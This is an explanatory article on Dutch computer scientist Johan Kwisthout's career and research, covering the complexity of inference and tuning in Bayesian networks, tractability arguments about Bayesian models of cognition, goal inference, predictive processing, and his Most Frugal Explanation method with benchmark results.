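# Johan Kwisthout: career and research, from Utrecht to the Donders Institute

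## Training and the Utrecht thesis on Bayesian networks, 1997–2009

Johan Kwisthout is a Dutch computer scientist who has been full professor of Probabilistic Graphical Models at Radboud University in Nijmegen since January 2024. He studies Bayesian networks, which are models for reasoning under uncertainty, and in particular how much computation it takes to get answers from them.

Kwisthout began studying computer science at the Open University, the Dutch distance-learning university, in 1997 and graduated in 2005. From 1999 to 2005 he also worked as a software engineer at Observator Instruments in Ridderkerk. In 2002 he started a master's in artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen, which he finished in 2006. In 2005 he worked as a research assistant at the Nijmegen institute that is now the Donders Center for Cognition, and began a doctorate at Utrecht University. He returned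 to Nijmegen as a postdoctoral researcher in 2009.

Kwisthout was interested in minds before he wrote his thesis. In 2005 he published a paper with Mehdi Dastani on software agents with uncertain beliefs, and in 2006 he presented work in Nijmegen on the role of joint attention in the evolution of language. His doctorate, however, was purely in computer science. He defended his thesis, *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Networks*, on 29 October 2009. His supervisors were Jan van Leeuwen, Linda van der Gaag, Hans Bodlaender and Gerard Tel. Van der Gaag worked on building and checking Bayesian networks and Bodlaender on the structure of graphs, and the thesis required knowledge of both subjects.

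### A network with two variables

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of tables. Each node of the graph stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another marks a direct dependence; the arrows may not form a cycle. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values, so the tables together define a joint probability distribution over the variables. Bayesian networks are one type of probabilistic graphical model, and some other types use graphs without arrows. In the thesis, Kwisthout called Bayesian networks "probabilistic networks".

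In an invented example, a network has an arrow from a disease to a test. One person in a hundred has the disease, so the disease's table holds the prior probability 0.01. The test is positive for 90% of the sick (its sensitivity) and 5% of the healthy (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 people, 100 are sick and 90 of them test positive, while 495 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. Of the 585 people who test positive, 90 have the disease, so the probability of disease given a positive test is about 0.154. Inference is the computation of such a probability from a network, given the observed values of some variables.

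Now suppose that an experienced doctor looks at the 0.154 and objects that a positive test ought to mean even odds. Some number in the tables must then be wrong, and parameter tuning is the search for changes that would give the desired output. If x is the false-positive rate, the posterior probability of disease is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99x)

and this reaches 0.5 when x is about 0.0091. The rate would have to fall from one in twenty to less than one in a hundred. Raising the sensitivity would not do, since even a perfect 1.0 lifts the posterior only to about 0.168. Raising the prior to about 0.053 would.

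This kind of calculation stays easy in a large network as long as only one parameter varies and inference is fast. In *The computational complexity of sensitivity analysis and parameter tuning*, Kwisthout and van der Gaag (2008) start from the known fact that when one parameter varies, the output is a ratio of two linear functions of that parameter, as in the formula above. Running inference for up to three values of the parameter is enough to find the constants in these functions.

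With two adjustable parameters, the formula gains a term that multiplies them together, because the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Each further parameter can double the number of terms, so thirty parameters from thirty different tables can give more than a billion terms in the numerator and as many in the denominator. Adjusting the parameters one at a time may miss the solution, since a change that is useless alone may be necessary in combination with others. If each parameter may take any value from 0 to 1, the best setting has every parameter at either 0 or 1, but that still leaves 2^30 combinations, and testing each one requires running inference on the whole network again.

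### Measuring the difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the input size. It is intractable if no such algorithm exists, but for nearly every problem in this field, proofs of intractability depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

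NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking one is quick.

PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of problems that a coin-flipping machine, running in polynomial time, answers correctly on more than half of its possible runs. The majority may be so small that no practical number of repetitions would reveal it. The inference problem of deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold fits this definition well. A machine can draw a random state of the network, table by table, and check whether the disease is present. The disease has a probability above one half if most runs end with it present, and not otherwise.

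NP^PP combines NP and PP. It contains problems in which one has to find a solution and checking that solution is itself a PP problem. Tuning looks like this, because a proposed setting of the parameters is easy to write down but verifying it requires inference. For a problem in co-NP^PP, a counterexample can be checked in the same way to verify the answer "no". A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

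The search for explanations shows the difference between NP and NP^PP. A MAP explanation is the most probable joint value of a chosen set of variables, given the observations. If the set contains all the unobserved variables, it is called the most probable explanation (MPE). Deciding whether some joint value is more probable than a given threshold is NP-complete for MPE, since checking a candidate only requires multiplying one entry from each probability table. The same problem is NP^PP-complete for MAP, because a candidate leaves some variables open and checking it requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways to fill them in.

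None of this takes account of the network's shape, which can greatly affect how much computation is needed. Fifty variables with two values each have 2^50 joint states, about 1.1 quadrillion, but an algorithm that exploits the graph may need far less computation than going through them all. It first links all parents of a common child and drops the directions of the arrows, which gives the moralised graph. It then covers this graph with overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree, such that every linked pair shares a group and the groups containing any one variable form a connected piece of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1. A variable with ten parents forces a treewidth of at least 10, which is why people who build networks try to keep the number of parents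 small.

At treewidth 4 no group has more than five variables, so fifty groups need roughly 50 × 2^5 = 1,600 table entries. At treewidth 20 the same estimate gives about 105 million. The number of entries still grows exponentially, but with the treewidth rather than the number of variables, which only multiplies the total. Problems with this property are called fixed-parameter tractable. For some chosen feature k of the input, they can be solved in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size n, where f can be any function. An algorithm that takes time n^k does not meet this definition because the exponent of n grows with k, even though the running time is polynomial for each fixed k.

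### What the thesis established

Inference is thus fast at low treewidth, but the main message of the thesis is that other tasks on Bayesian networks often are not. Kwisthout examined tasks that add a further demand to inference, including tuning, checking for monotonicity and listing several solutions in order. He showed that they are complete for various classes of the counting hierarchy, which is built by nesting NP-like and PP-like questions. Many stayed hard at bounded treewidth. Some of the classes had no other complete problem of practical origin, which made the work of interest to complexity theorists as well.

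Kwisthout and van der Gaag proved that tuning is NP^PP-complete by encoding a logical formula as a Bayesian network, a technique that James Park and Adnan Darwiche had used for MAP. They started from a problem already known to be NP^PP-complete. The formula's variables are split into two groups, and the task is to decide whether some assignment to the first group makes the formula true for at least half of the assignments to the second. In the network, each variable becomes a node with a fifty-fifty prior, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose probability table is its truth table. The probability that the top node is true then equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula.

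Their example is the formula "neither V1 nor V2, and not V3", with V1 and V2 in the first group. Only one of the eight truth assignments satisfies it, so the top node starts with probability 1/8. Setting the priors of V1 and V2 to zero makes both variables false and raises the probability to 1/2. Priors between 0 and 1 give an average over the truth assignments to V1 and V2, which cannot exceed the probability under the best assignment. Tuning can therefore reach 1/2 if and only if the answer to the logical problem is "yes", so a fast method for tuning would give a fast method for every problem in NP^PP.

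Restricting the network to a polytree, whose graph has no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, makes inference easy but leaves tuning NP-complete. In the construction used to show this, no variable has more than two parents, so the treewidth is at most 2. If one instead limits the number of adjustable tables and the number of parents of their variables, tuning becomes PP-complete, as hard as plain inference. Kwisthout and van der Gaag concluded that tuning is tractable only under both restrictions at once. As a rough illustration, ten free parameters in the fifty-variable network of treewidth 4 mean 1,024 settings at 1,600 table entries each, or about 1.6 million entries, which a computer can process easily. Forty free parameters in the same network mean well over a quadrillion entries.

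Checking a Bayesian network for monotonicity tests whether it respects common sense. In many medical networks, for example, more severe symptoms should never make a severe disease less likely. The basic hardness result predates Kwisthout's doctorate. In 2004, van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders proved in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* that verifying the property is co-NP^PP-complete, and still co-NP-complete on polytrees. A counterexample consists of two sets of observations, one at least as severe as the other on every count, where the more severe set makes severe disease less likely. Confirming a counterexample requires inference in the network.

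In *The Computational Complexity of Monotonicity in Probabilistic Networks* (2007), Kwisthout studied variants of the question. The weak form considers each observed variable separately and allows some to push the output up and others to push it down. It is also co-NP^PP-complete. He then dropped the assumption that the values come in a fixed order. "Severe, moderate, absent" has a natural order, but the possible findings of a brain scan in his example (tumour, fracture, lesion) do not. The example network is monotone in scan and memory if fracture ranks above lesion, but not if the two are swapped. A variable with k values has k! orderings, and the problem now includes finding a good one. Kwisthout placed this problem higher in the counting hierarchy, but only for networks that store their tables in compressed form. He left the exact class open for ordinary tables.

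Kwisthout also worked on qualitative networks, which replace each probability table with signs. A plus on an arrow means that higher values of one variable make higher values of the other more likely. Inference with signs takes polynomial time, because each node's sign can change at most twice, but the results are less precise. *Complexity Results for Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Kwisthout and Tel, 2008) illustrates this with a network fragment about radiotherapy, which lengthens life by shrinking a tumour but shortens it by leaving scar tissue. The plus and minus combine into a question mark, leaving the overall effect undetermined, even though the underlying probabilities clearly favour the therapy, with a chance of living at least six weeks of about 0.66 with it and about 0.37 without.

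Other researchers had proposed finer signs, or intervals of strength, to settle such conflicts. Kwisthout and Tel showed that inference with intervals is NP-hard. Their proof relies on the fact that the sum of three intervals can depend on which two are added first, because influences cannot go beyond −1 or 1. They used two of the possible results as "true" and "false" to encode a satisfiability problem. They expected the simpler schemes with strong and weak signs to be hard too, but did not prove it.

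### Why low treewidth is necessary

Low treewidth was known to be sufficient for fast inference. In the last months of his doctorate, Kwisthout studied whether a general method could be fast without it. In *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (August 2009), he and Bodlaender concluded that none could. A version with van der Gaag as third author, *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, followed at a conference in 2010.

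The result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that for some constant c greater than 1, solving 3SAT with n variables takes time at least on the order of c^n. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from clauses of three literals can be satisfied. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a 3SAT algorithm slower than every polynomial but faster than every exponential would refute the hypothesis without refuting P ≠ NP.

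The proof uses a lower bound that Dániel Marx had found for constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving values to variables so that a list of pairwise restrictions all hold. Kwisthout and colleagues translate such a problem into a Bayesian network with a true-or-false node for every restriction, and ask whether all these nodes can be true together. A single "and" node with every restriction as its parent would make the treewidth much larger than that of the original problem. They therefore string many small "and" nodes along the tree of groups that defines the treewidth, which adds at most three to it. A general inference algorithm that was fast on networks with high treewidth would then be equally fast on constraint satisfaction, and Marx had shown that this would contradict the hypothesis. In the resulting bound, the exponent of the running time grows at least about as fast as the treewidth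 divided by its logarithm. Existing algorithms are already close to this bound.

The bound applies to algorithms that must accept any network, with variables that may have any number of values. It does not rule out special methods that exploit some other regularity, such as a particular pattern of arrows, though the authors said they did not know whether a useful one exists. In the trivial case where no variable actually depends on its parents, inference is easy whatever the graph looks like.

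Under their assumptions, these theorems rule out a program that is fast on every input. Inference on a given network of fifty variables may still be fast, and the theorems do not establish how often slow cases occur in practice. A hospital whose network has treewidth 4, for example, can easily run exact inference. The theorems do help a developer decide when to stop looking for a better algorithm and start simplifying the model. The thesis also recommends simplifying, by tuning few parameters and requiring monotonicity for few variables. Developers can instead settle for approximate answers, though Kwisthout and colleagues in Nijmegen later argued that this does not remove the hardness.

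The assumptions remain unproved. P versus NP, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was still open in late November 2026. A proof that P equals NP would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis and make MPE solvable in polynomial time. Inference might still be intractable, because PP could be larger than P.

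## The work with Iris van Rooij, Todd Wareham and Mark Blokpoel

After his doctorate, Kwisthout moved from computer science towards the study of the mind. From 2009 to 2011 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University's Institute for Computing and Information Sciences. He lectured at Leiden University's computer science institute in 2012 and was a postdoc at the Donders Center for Cognition in Nijmegen from 2012 to 2016. From 2013 he was also a senior lecturer in Radboud's artificial intelligence department. He was an assistant professor at both the center and the department from 2016 to 2020.

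By 2010 Kwisthout was working with three people who shared his interest in hard computations. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at the Donders Institute, had argued in 2008 that theories of cognition should include only computations that a mind can finish in a realistic time. Todd Wareham, a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, had developed a method with her for finding which features of the input make a cognitive model intractable. Mark Blokpoel was a master's student in computer science at Radboud who had taken van Rooij's course Cognition & Complexity and wanted to know how people can understand each other so quickly. Kwisthout knew which computations on Bayesian networks were hard, and many theories of the mind had come to depend on such computations.

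### An intractable theory needs restrictions

The group's argument starts from the distinction between three levels of theory that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982. A computational theory specifies, as a mathematical function, which output the mind produces for each input. An algorithmic theory describes the steps from input to output, and an implementational theory describes the physical process that carries them out. Most Bayesian theories of perception, language and reasoning are computational. For example, such a theory may state that a listener settles on the most probable meaning of a sentence, without specifying how the listener finds it.

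People usually manage this within a second or so. But if the proposed function is NP-hard, no brain can compute it that quickly for every input, whatever steps it uses, unless P = NP. Checking every combination of 60 yes-or-no hypotheses, at a billion combinations a second, would take more than 36 years. Better algorithms exist for many inputs, but none is fast on all of them. The theory therefore cannot be right as it stands. Either people compute a different function, or they compute this one only for certain inputs, which the theory should specify.

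The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues wrote in 2008 that intractability rules out probabilistic inference in Bayesian networks, even approximate inference, as a model of cognition. Kwisthout and his co-authors instead wanted to keep the Bayesian models and add the missing restrictions.

### The 2011 letter on approximation

Many Bayesian modellers, among them Nick Chater and Adam Sanborn, had already answered the charge of intractability by saying that the mind only approximates the Bayesian solution. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij replied in a 2011 letter to the journal *Cognitive Science*, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, that this answer is usually mathematically wrong. Bayesian modelling was growing fast, from one symposium and five papers at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting in 2000 to more than a hundred papers and posters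 at the 2010 meeting.

Their example was the most probable explanation (MPE), and they considered two senses of approximating it. One is to find an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum, which Abdelbar and Hedetniemi had proved NP-hard in 1998. The other is to find any explanation whose probability given the observations is at least some threshold q. Shimony had proved in 1994 that this is NP-hard for every q between 0 and 1, so lowering the threshold does not make the problem tractable in general.

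The networks that encode logical formulas, which Kwisthout had used in his thesis work on tuning, suggest why. If the only observation is that the top node, which stands for the whole formula, is true, then every assignment that satisfies the formula has a positive probability and every other assignment has probability zero. An algorithm that always found an explanation at least a thousandth as probable as the best one would therefore find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

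The letter contained no new theorems and did not deny that brains use quick and inexact methods. It also offered an explanation for why modellers often see approximation algorithms finish quickly with good results. Such an algorithm performs well on some inputs, while the theory it is supposed to implement covers all inputs. The remedy is to state in the theory which inputs it covers. For instance, if the beliefs form a network of low treewidth, even computing the MPE exactly is tractable.

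### When sampling works

Sampling is a common form of approximation in Bayesian models of the mind. One draws random cases and takes the most frequent answer instead of adding up all the probabilities. Edward Vul and colleagues reported in 2009 that a few samples can be enough for a good decision. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (2013), Kwisthout and van Rooij accepted that this holds in some situations and asked what those situations have in common.

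The number of samples needed depends heavily on the margin of the vote. Suppose there are two candidate explanations and the better one wins in 90% of cases. By a standard bound, 15 samples are then enough to identify it with 99% certainty. If it wins in only 50.1% of cases, the same bound gives about 2.3 million samples, and in a large network the margin can be far smaller still.

Kwisthout and van Rooij also found that modellers rarely defined "approximation". They separated three meanings:

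- A value-approximation is almost as probable as the best explanation but may look nothing like it.
- A structure-approximation resembles the best explanation but may be much less probable.
- An expectation-approximation is very likely to be the best explanation itself, with a small chance of error.

Success in one sense of approximation does not imply success in another. Problems that are hard to solve exactly also differ in whether they can be approximated. In the knapsack problem, which asks for a subset of numbers that adds up to a given total, a fast algorithm can get within any desired margin of the optimum. But unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation of the largest group of mutually linked nodes in a graph.

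They therefore asked anyone who claims that approximation makes a model tractable to do four things. The modeller should first define the approximation. If the approximation is still intractable, they should name the features of the input that are limited in real life, prove that these limits make the approximation tractable, and give evidence that the limits hold.

Their own test case was the Most Simple Explanation, which Kwisthout had introduced in 2010 and which is related to his later Most Frugal Explanation method. It is the explanation that is most probable for the largest number of settings of the unobserved background variables. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random setting and computes the best explanation for it, then takes a majority vote. It is fast if the network has low treewidth, each variable has few values, and two random settings seldom lead to different explanations.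 Computing the Most Simple Explanation exactly remains intractable under the same restrictions, so approximation helps here, and Kwisthout and van Rooij called it neither a panacea nor a placebo.

The evidence for the restrictions was thin. They supported low treewidth by analogy with machine learning, where limiting treewidth keeps a network from fitting noise in the data. They cited theoretical work for the agreement between random settings, but knew of no empirical study of human beliefs that confirmed it. The analysis shows how people could make such inferences quickly, but experiments are needed to test whether they do it this way.

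### Inferring other people's goals

The group's most detailed case is the way people work out what others are trying to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer assumes that other people choose actions that serve their goals. The observer can then estimate how probable an action is for each possible goal, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

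Pr(goal | action, environment) ∝ Pr(action | goal, environment) × Pr(goal | environment)

The observer infers the goal for which this value is highest. In the experiments, participants watched a figure move through a maze with three possible destinations and judged where it was heading, and the model accounted for their judgments.

Blokpoel analysed the model in his master's thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (2010), in which he thanked Kwisthout for his hard work. The two published the results with van Rooij and Theo van der Weide in a conference paper of the same title that year. In 2013 they published a longer article, *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, with Wareham as a fifth author.

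Baker and colleagues had used three versions of the model. In the first, the person observed has one fixed goal; in the second, the goal can change over time; in the third, the person pursues a series of subgoals that serve a larger goal. Blokpoel showed that the networks for these versions have treewidths of at most 3, 4 and 5, however long the observation lasts. All three are therefore tractable, but only because they allow one goal at a time, or one subgoal within a larger plan.

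People often pursue several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble and sees him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. Blokpoel gave the model a separate variable for each goal. A single variable covering every combination of goals would need about 3.5 billion values for twenty goals with three values each.

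This extended model is NP-hard. The proof translates a 3SAT formula into a scene that someone observes. Each goal stands for a variable of the formula, each action stands for a clause, and the successive states of the world record whether all clauses so far are true. An observer who sees every action succeed and infers a combination of goals that explains the actions has solved the formula.

Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues then tested which restrictions would make the extended model tractable. Some intuitive candidates failed:

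- Limiting goals, actions and states to two values each does not help, because the proof uses only two.
- Having many observations does not help, since one can add uninformative actions to any hard case.
- Having few observations does not help either, because a single action variable can encode the whole formula. This step depends on a compact description of that variable's probability table, which would have 2^k rows for k two-valued goals if one wrote it out in full.

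Limiting the number of simultaneous goals does make the computation fast, provided each variable has a bounded number of values, because the treewidth grows only with the number of goals. The limit on goals is plausible, since people who act on many goals at once would have trouble planning their own behaviour.

The second restriction they found is that the best explanation must be highly probable. In the kitchen example, Blokpoel gave the best combination, slight hunger and a wish for something sweet, a probability of 0.6. A search can drop any partial explanation whose probability falls below 0.6, and at most one partial explanation of a given set of variables can stay above that level. More generally, at most 1/p partial explanations of the same variables can stay above a threshold p.

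This reasoning is sound if p is the joint probability of the explanation and the observations, but not if p is the probability of the explanation given the observations, as in the kitchen figures. If a formula has exactly one solution, that solution has a conditional probability of 1 but may still be very hard to find. The 2011 letter reports that finding an explanation above a given conditional probability is NP-hard for every threshold. The result therefore does not establish that people can quickly infer goals whenever the evidence is unambiguous, although Blokpoel read it that way.

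Together, the two restrictions lead to the prediction that people infer goals quickly and accurately if the goals are few or the best explanation is highly probable, and become slow or inaccurate when neither holds. Blokpoel proposed an experiment to test this but did not run it. In a 2011 study of communication, van Rooij, Kwisthout and others derived similar conditions for a listener recognising a speaker's intention.

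*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reviews later advances that make goal inference tractable for a fixed set of possible goals, and extends the approach to very large or infinite sets. The advances for fixed sets do not contradict the hardness result, because a fixed set is itself a restriction. If a person may hold any combination of thirty yes-or-no goals, a complete list has more than a billion entries.

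### Behaving "as if"

Chater and Mike Oaksford made the more fundamental objection that people need not carry out the calculations in a rational theory, but only behave as if they did. They borrowed an analogy from Marr. Aerodynamics helps to explain why birds can fly, but birds know nothing about aerodynamics, so the difficulty of aerodynamic calculations does not stop them from flying.

This work defended rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John Anderson introduced in 1990. The researcher specifies a cognitive system's goals and environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour and compares it with data. Anderson called the computational limits the "true Achilles heel" of the method. Chater and Oaksford proposed that researchers could sometimes make no assumptions about these limits.

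In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014, in print 2018), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, including Kwisthout and Wareham, examined five possible meanings of "as if". They argued that none of them removes the problem of intractability.

Taken most literally, the bird analogy means that the brain gets the right output by some physical process other than computation. The authors replied that no known physical system solves NP-hard problems efficiently. Some researchers had claimed that soap bubbles do so when they form the shortest network connecting a set of points, but that claim did not hold up. The authors extended this limit to quantum computers, where it is widely conjectured but unproven.

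Chater and Oaksford may instead have meant that the computation is unconscious, or that a neural network performs it without explicit probabilities. Hardness applies in both cases, because it holds for every algorithm.

A third possibility is that evolution or learning has done the computation in advance. If evolution only selected the function, the brain still has to compute it for each new input. The brain could instead look up answers that evolution stored, but people understand sentences and scenes that no one has encountered before. Chater and Oaksford themselves accepted that perception requires some computation on the spot.

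The heuristic reading is closest to what many psychologists believe. Oaksford and Chater wrote in 1998 that heuristics may often solve an intractable problem, or come close enough to be useful. But a fast heuristic must differ from an intractable function on infinitely many inputs, because if there were only finitely many exceptions, one could store them in a table and compute the function quickly. On those inputs the rational theory and the heuristic predict different responses, so evidence for one counts against the other. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham had already concluded in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (2010) that the researcher should then revise the theory to describe what the heuristic computes.

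The last reading is approximation, which is just a heuristic if the error has no limit. If there is a limit, the modeller must show that a fast algorithm can stay within it, and the hardness results from the 2011 letter apply again.

An anonymous reviewer suggested that an intractable theory can serve as a placeholder until researchers find the right one. The authors agreed that such theories can be useful for a while, and objected only to treating their intractability as permanently irrelevant. This leaves room for a modest version of the "as if" view, in which a researcher claims only that people come close to the optimum in the situations studied so far. That claim contradicts no theorem, but it gives no reason to expect the same in larger or unfamiliar situations, where the speed of human thought most needs explaining.

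### The predictive brain

From 2013 to 2017, van Rooij and Kwisthout supervised Maria Otworowska's doctoral project "Turing's razor", on how a brain could approximate Bayesian inference efficiently. One theory in neuroscience, predictive processing, already seemed to answer this question. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct its internal model. The philosopher Andy Clark wrote in 2013 that the theory provides "a computationally tractable version of the so-called Bayesian Brain Hypothesis".

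In 2020 Kwisthout and van Rooij examined this claim by splitting the process into three tasks. The brain has to derive a prediction from its current hypotheses, compare it with the input, and explain away the error, for instance by changing the hypotheses. The whole process is tractable only if each task is. They treated each level of the brain's model as a Bayesian network and did not restrict the network's structure, because the theory is supposed to cover everything the cortex does.

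Neuroscientists disagree on whether the brain computes a whole probability distribution or only its best guess, so Kwisthout and van Rooij analysed both versions. They found that making predictions and explaining away errors are intractable, even approximately, unless the networks are restricted. Dividing inference into small steps of prediction and correction does not make it tractable, because a single step can be intractable.

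The work left the question open. The brain's networks may well have a structure that makes these tasks easy, but the theory would have to specify that structure. *The Bayesian Brain and Predictive Processing*, a philosophical critique published online in April 2026, goes further and uses the 2020 proofs to call Clark's claim "fundamentally mistaken". The proofs support this only for a theory without restrictions. They do not show that real brains fail to meet the conditions that make the computation tractable.

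### Tutorials and a textbook

The group put much effort into teaching other cognitive scientists to do such analyses. In 2012 Kwisthout and van Rooij organised a workshop called "Scaling models of cognition to the real world" at a conference on cognitive modelling, with Wareham and Blokpoel among the speakers. In 2013 all four gave a tutorial, "Computational Complexity Analysis for Cognitive Scientists", at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, and in November they taught a graduate workshop in Eindhoven. In May 2014 Kwisthout, van Rooij, Clark, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and Bill Phillips brought critics and defenders of the Bayesian brain together for a week-long workshop on human probabilistic inference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden.

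Cambridge University Press published their textbook, *Cognition and Intractability: A Guide to Classical and Parameterized Complexity Analysis*, in 2019. It teaches the two kinds of analysis that the goal-inference study combined: classical proofs that a model is intractable, and parameterized analysis to find which restrictions would make it tractable.

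## Approximation, predictive processing and brain-inspired hardware

Kwisthout, van Rooij and Wareham had argued that approximation does not make Bayesian inference tractable in general, though it can work under the right conditions. In Nijmegen, Kwisthout looked for methods that exploit such conditions. He also studied how a predicting brain could learn new things, and since 2018 he has worked on computers that imitate networks of neurons.

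### Most Frugal Explanation

Finding a MAP explanation takes a lot of computation, largely because of the intermediate variables, which are neither observed nor part of the explanation. Most of these variables hardly matter. In Kwisthout's example, Mr Jones left home on time but has not arrived at work. Whether he has to change trains is relevant, but the colour of his coat is not, unless he happened to walk past a bank robbery and someone mistook him for a policeman.

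In *Most Frugal Explanations* (2013) and the longer *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (2014), Kwisthout extended his Most Simple Explanation, which treats all intermediate variables as irrelevant. The new method adds up probabilities over the relevant ones and samples only the rest. Wareham suggested the name. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the intermediate variables into relevant and less relevant ones.
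2. Give each less relevant variable a random value.
3. Find the most probable explanation given these values and the observations, adding up probabilities over the relevant variables only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times and keep the explanation that wins most often.

In an invented example, a doctor wants to explain a patient's tiredness. The doctor treats the iron in the patient's diet as relevant, and coffee at breakfast and a cold office as less relevant. Five draws might give this tally:

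| Draw | Coffee | Cold office | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | anaemia |
| 2 | no | no | anaemia |
| 3 | yes | yes | thyroid disease |
| 4 | no | yes | anaemia |
| 5 | no | no | anaemia |

Anaemia wins by four to one. The winner can differ from the MAP explanation even if one tries every combination of values, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. In Kwisthout's example, a variable has three equally likely values. One explanation has probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 under these values, and a second has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The first wins two of the three votes, but the second has the higher average probability, 0.4 against 0.3.

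Kwisthout defined the relevance of a variable as the share of situations in which changing its value changes the best explanation. A situation here is a combination of values for all the other intermediate variables. Computing this share is itself NP-hard, so in practice someone has to estimate it or know it from experience.

He illustrated the method with Alarm, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. It has 37 variables: eight diagnoses, sixteen observable findings and thirteen intermediate variables. If blood pressure and the pressure in the lung capillaries are high and all other findings are normal, the MAP explanation is a loss of blood volume, with a probability of 0.58. When five intermediate variables were treated as relevant, this explanation was the most probable for 31% of the value combinations of the other eight, and the next most frequent explanation for 24%. When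 three more were treated as relevant, it was always the most probable, so a single draw would have been enough.

Finding the Most Frugal Explanation exactly is even harder than MAP, because it also requires counting how often each explanation is the most probable. Kwisthout showed that a fast algorithm can find it with a small chance of error under the same conditions as the Most Simple Explanation, provided few variables are relevant. He considered these conditions more realistic than those that make MAP tractable.

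He also tested the method on 91 random networks of 40 variables, each with five variables to explain. When he treated no variables as relevant, the result differed from the MAP explanation in about two of the five variables and was on average 66% as probable. The average rose to 82% when he included the five most relevant variables, and to 91% when he included all those with a relevance above 0.25, about half of the intermediate variables. Including more made little difference.

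### The benchmark study

In 2022 Kwisthout tested whether the method saves time on networks that other researchers had built for practical use. Kwisthout and Schroeder published an extended version in 2024, *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*. Besides Alarm, the study used Barley (growing malting barley without pesticides, 48 variables), Andes (modelling what a student knows, 223 variables) and Hailfinder (forecasting severe weather, 56 variables).

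The study compared two versions of Most Frugal Explanation with an exact algorithm and with Annealed MAP, a leading approximation method that improves an explanation through local changes. One version estimated the relevance of variables while it ran. The other used precomputed estimates, which stood in for an expert's background knowledge. For each network, the researchers drew ten random sets of observations and ran every query five times. The table gives the average time in seconds and the average number of variables with a wrong value, in that order.

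| Network (variables to explain) | Exact | Annealed MAP | Frugal, relevance estimated during the run | Frugal, relevance known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (8) | 0.014 | 0.15; 0.08 wrong | 0.15; 0.42 wrong | 0.013; 0.70 wrong |
| Barley (4) | 1.5 | 121; 0.46 wrong | 2,420; 1.38 wrong | 1.5; 1.66 wrong |
| Andes (5) | 0.16 | 6.3; 0.04 wrong | 188; 0.26 wrong | 0.15; 0.56 wrong |
| Hailfinder (5) | 0.005 | 0.29; 0.70 wrong | 1.5; 1.42 wrong | 0.006; 1.84 wrong |

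When relevance was already known, Most Frugal Explanation was much faster than Annealed MAP but less accurate, and it was no faster than the exact algorithm. These running times exclude estimating relevance beforehand, which took 11 to 78 seconds per variable on the Alarm network. Estimating relevance during the run was too slow to be useful on the larger networks.

Kwisthout and Schroeder called the results inconclusive. Their software library had no efficient routine for MAP, which Most Frugal Explanation needs for every draw, so they also had to keep the number of variables to explain small. The original tests of Annealed MAP had used twenty. Using Annealed MAP inside their own method made it much faster on Hailfinder with ten variables to explain, but the errors were so large that they considered the combination almost unusable.

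Another weakness is that random values can contradict each other or the observations when some variables are fully determined by their parents. The researchers worked around this by replacing zeros in the probability tables with tiny positive numbers. The study gives no evidence that the method is worth using in practice, although a better implementation might change that.

### Making the chance of error depend on a parameter

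In 2015, Kwisthout proposed fixed-error randomized tractability to describe when sampling works. Unlike fixed-parameter tractability, it requires the running time to stay polynomial even when the parameter k is large, but it allows the probability of a correct answer to depend on k. This probability must be at least 1/2 + f(k), where f(k) is positive but may shrink quickly as k grows.

Donselaar (2018), in *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time*, worked out the theory in a project that Kwisthout led from 2017 to 2021 with a grant from the Dutch research council NWO. His main example is the problem of deciding whether the probability of some event exceeds a threshold q, given that it differs from q by at least ε. The algorithm draws one random state of the network. If the event occurs in it, the algorithm answers "yes" with probability 1 − q/2, and otherwise with probability 1/2 − q/2.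 The overall chance of a "yes" is then

1/2 + (Pr(event) − q)/2

so the answer is correct with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε/2. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the true probability is 0.4, the algorithm answers "yes" 55% of the time.

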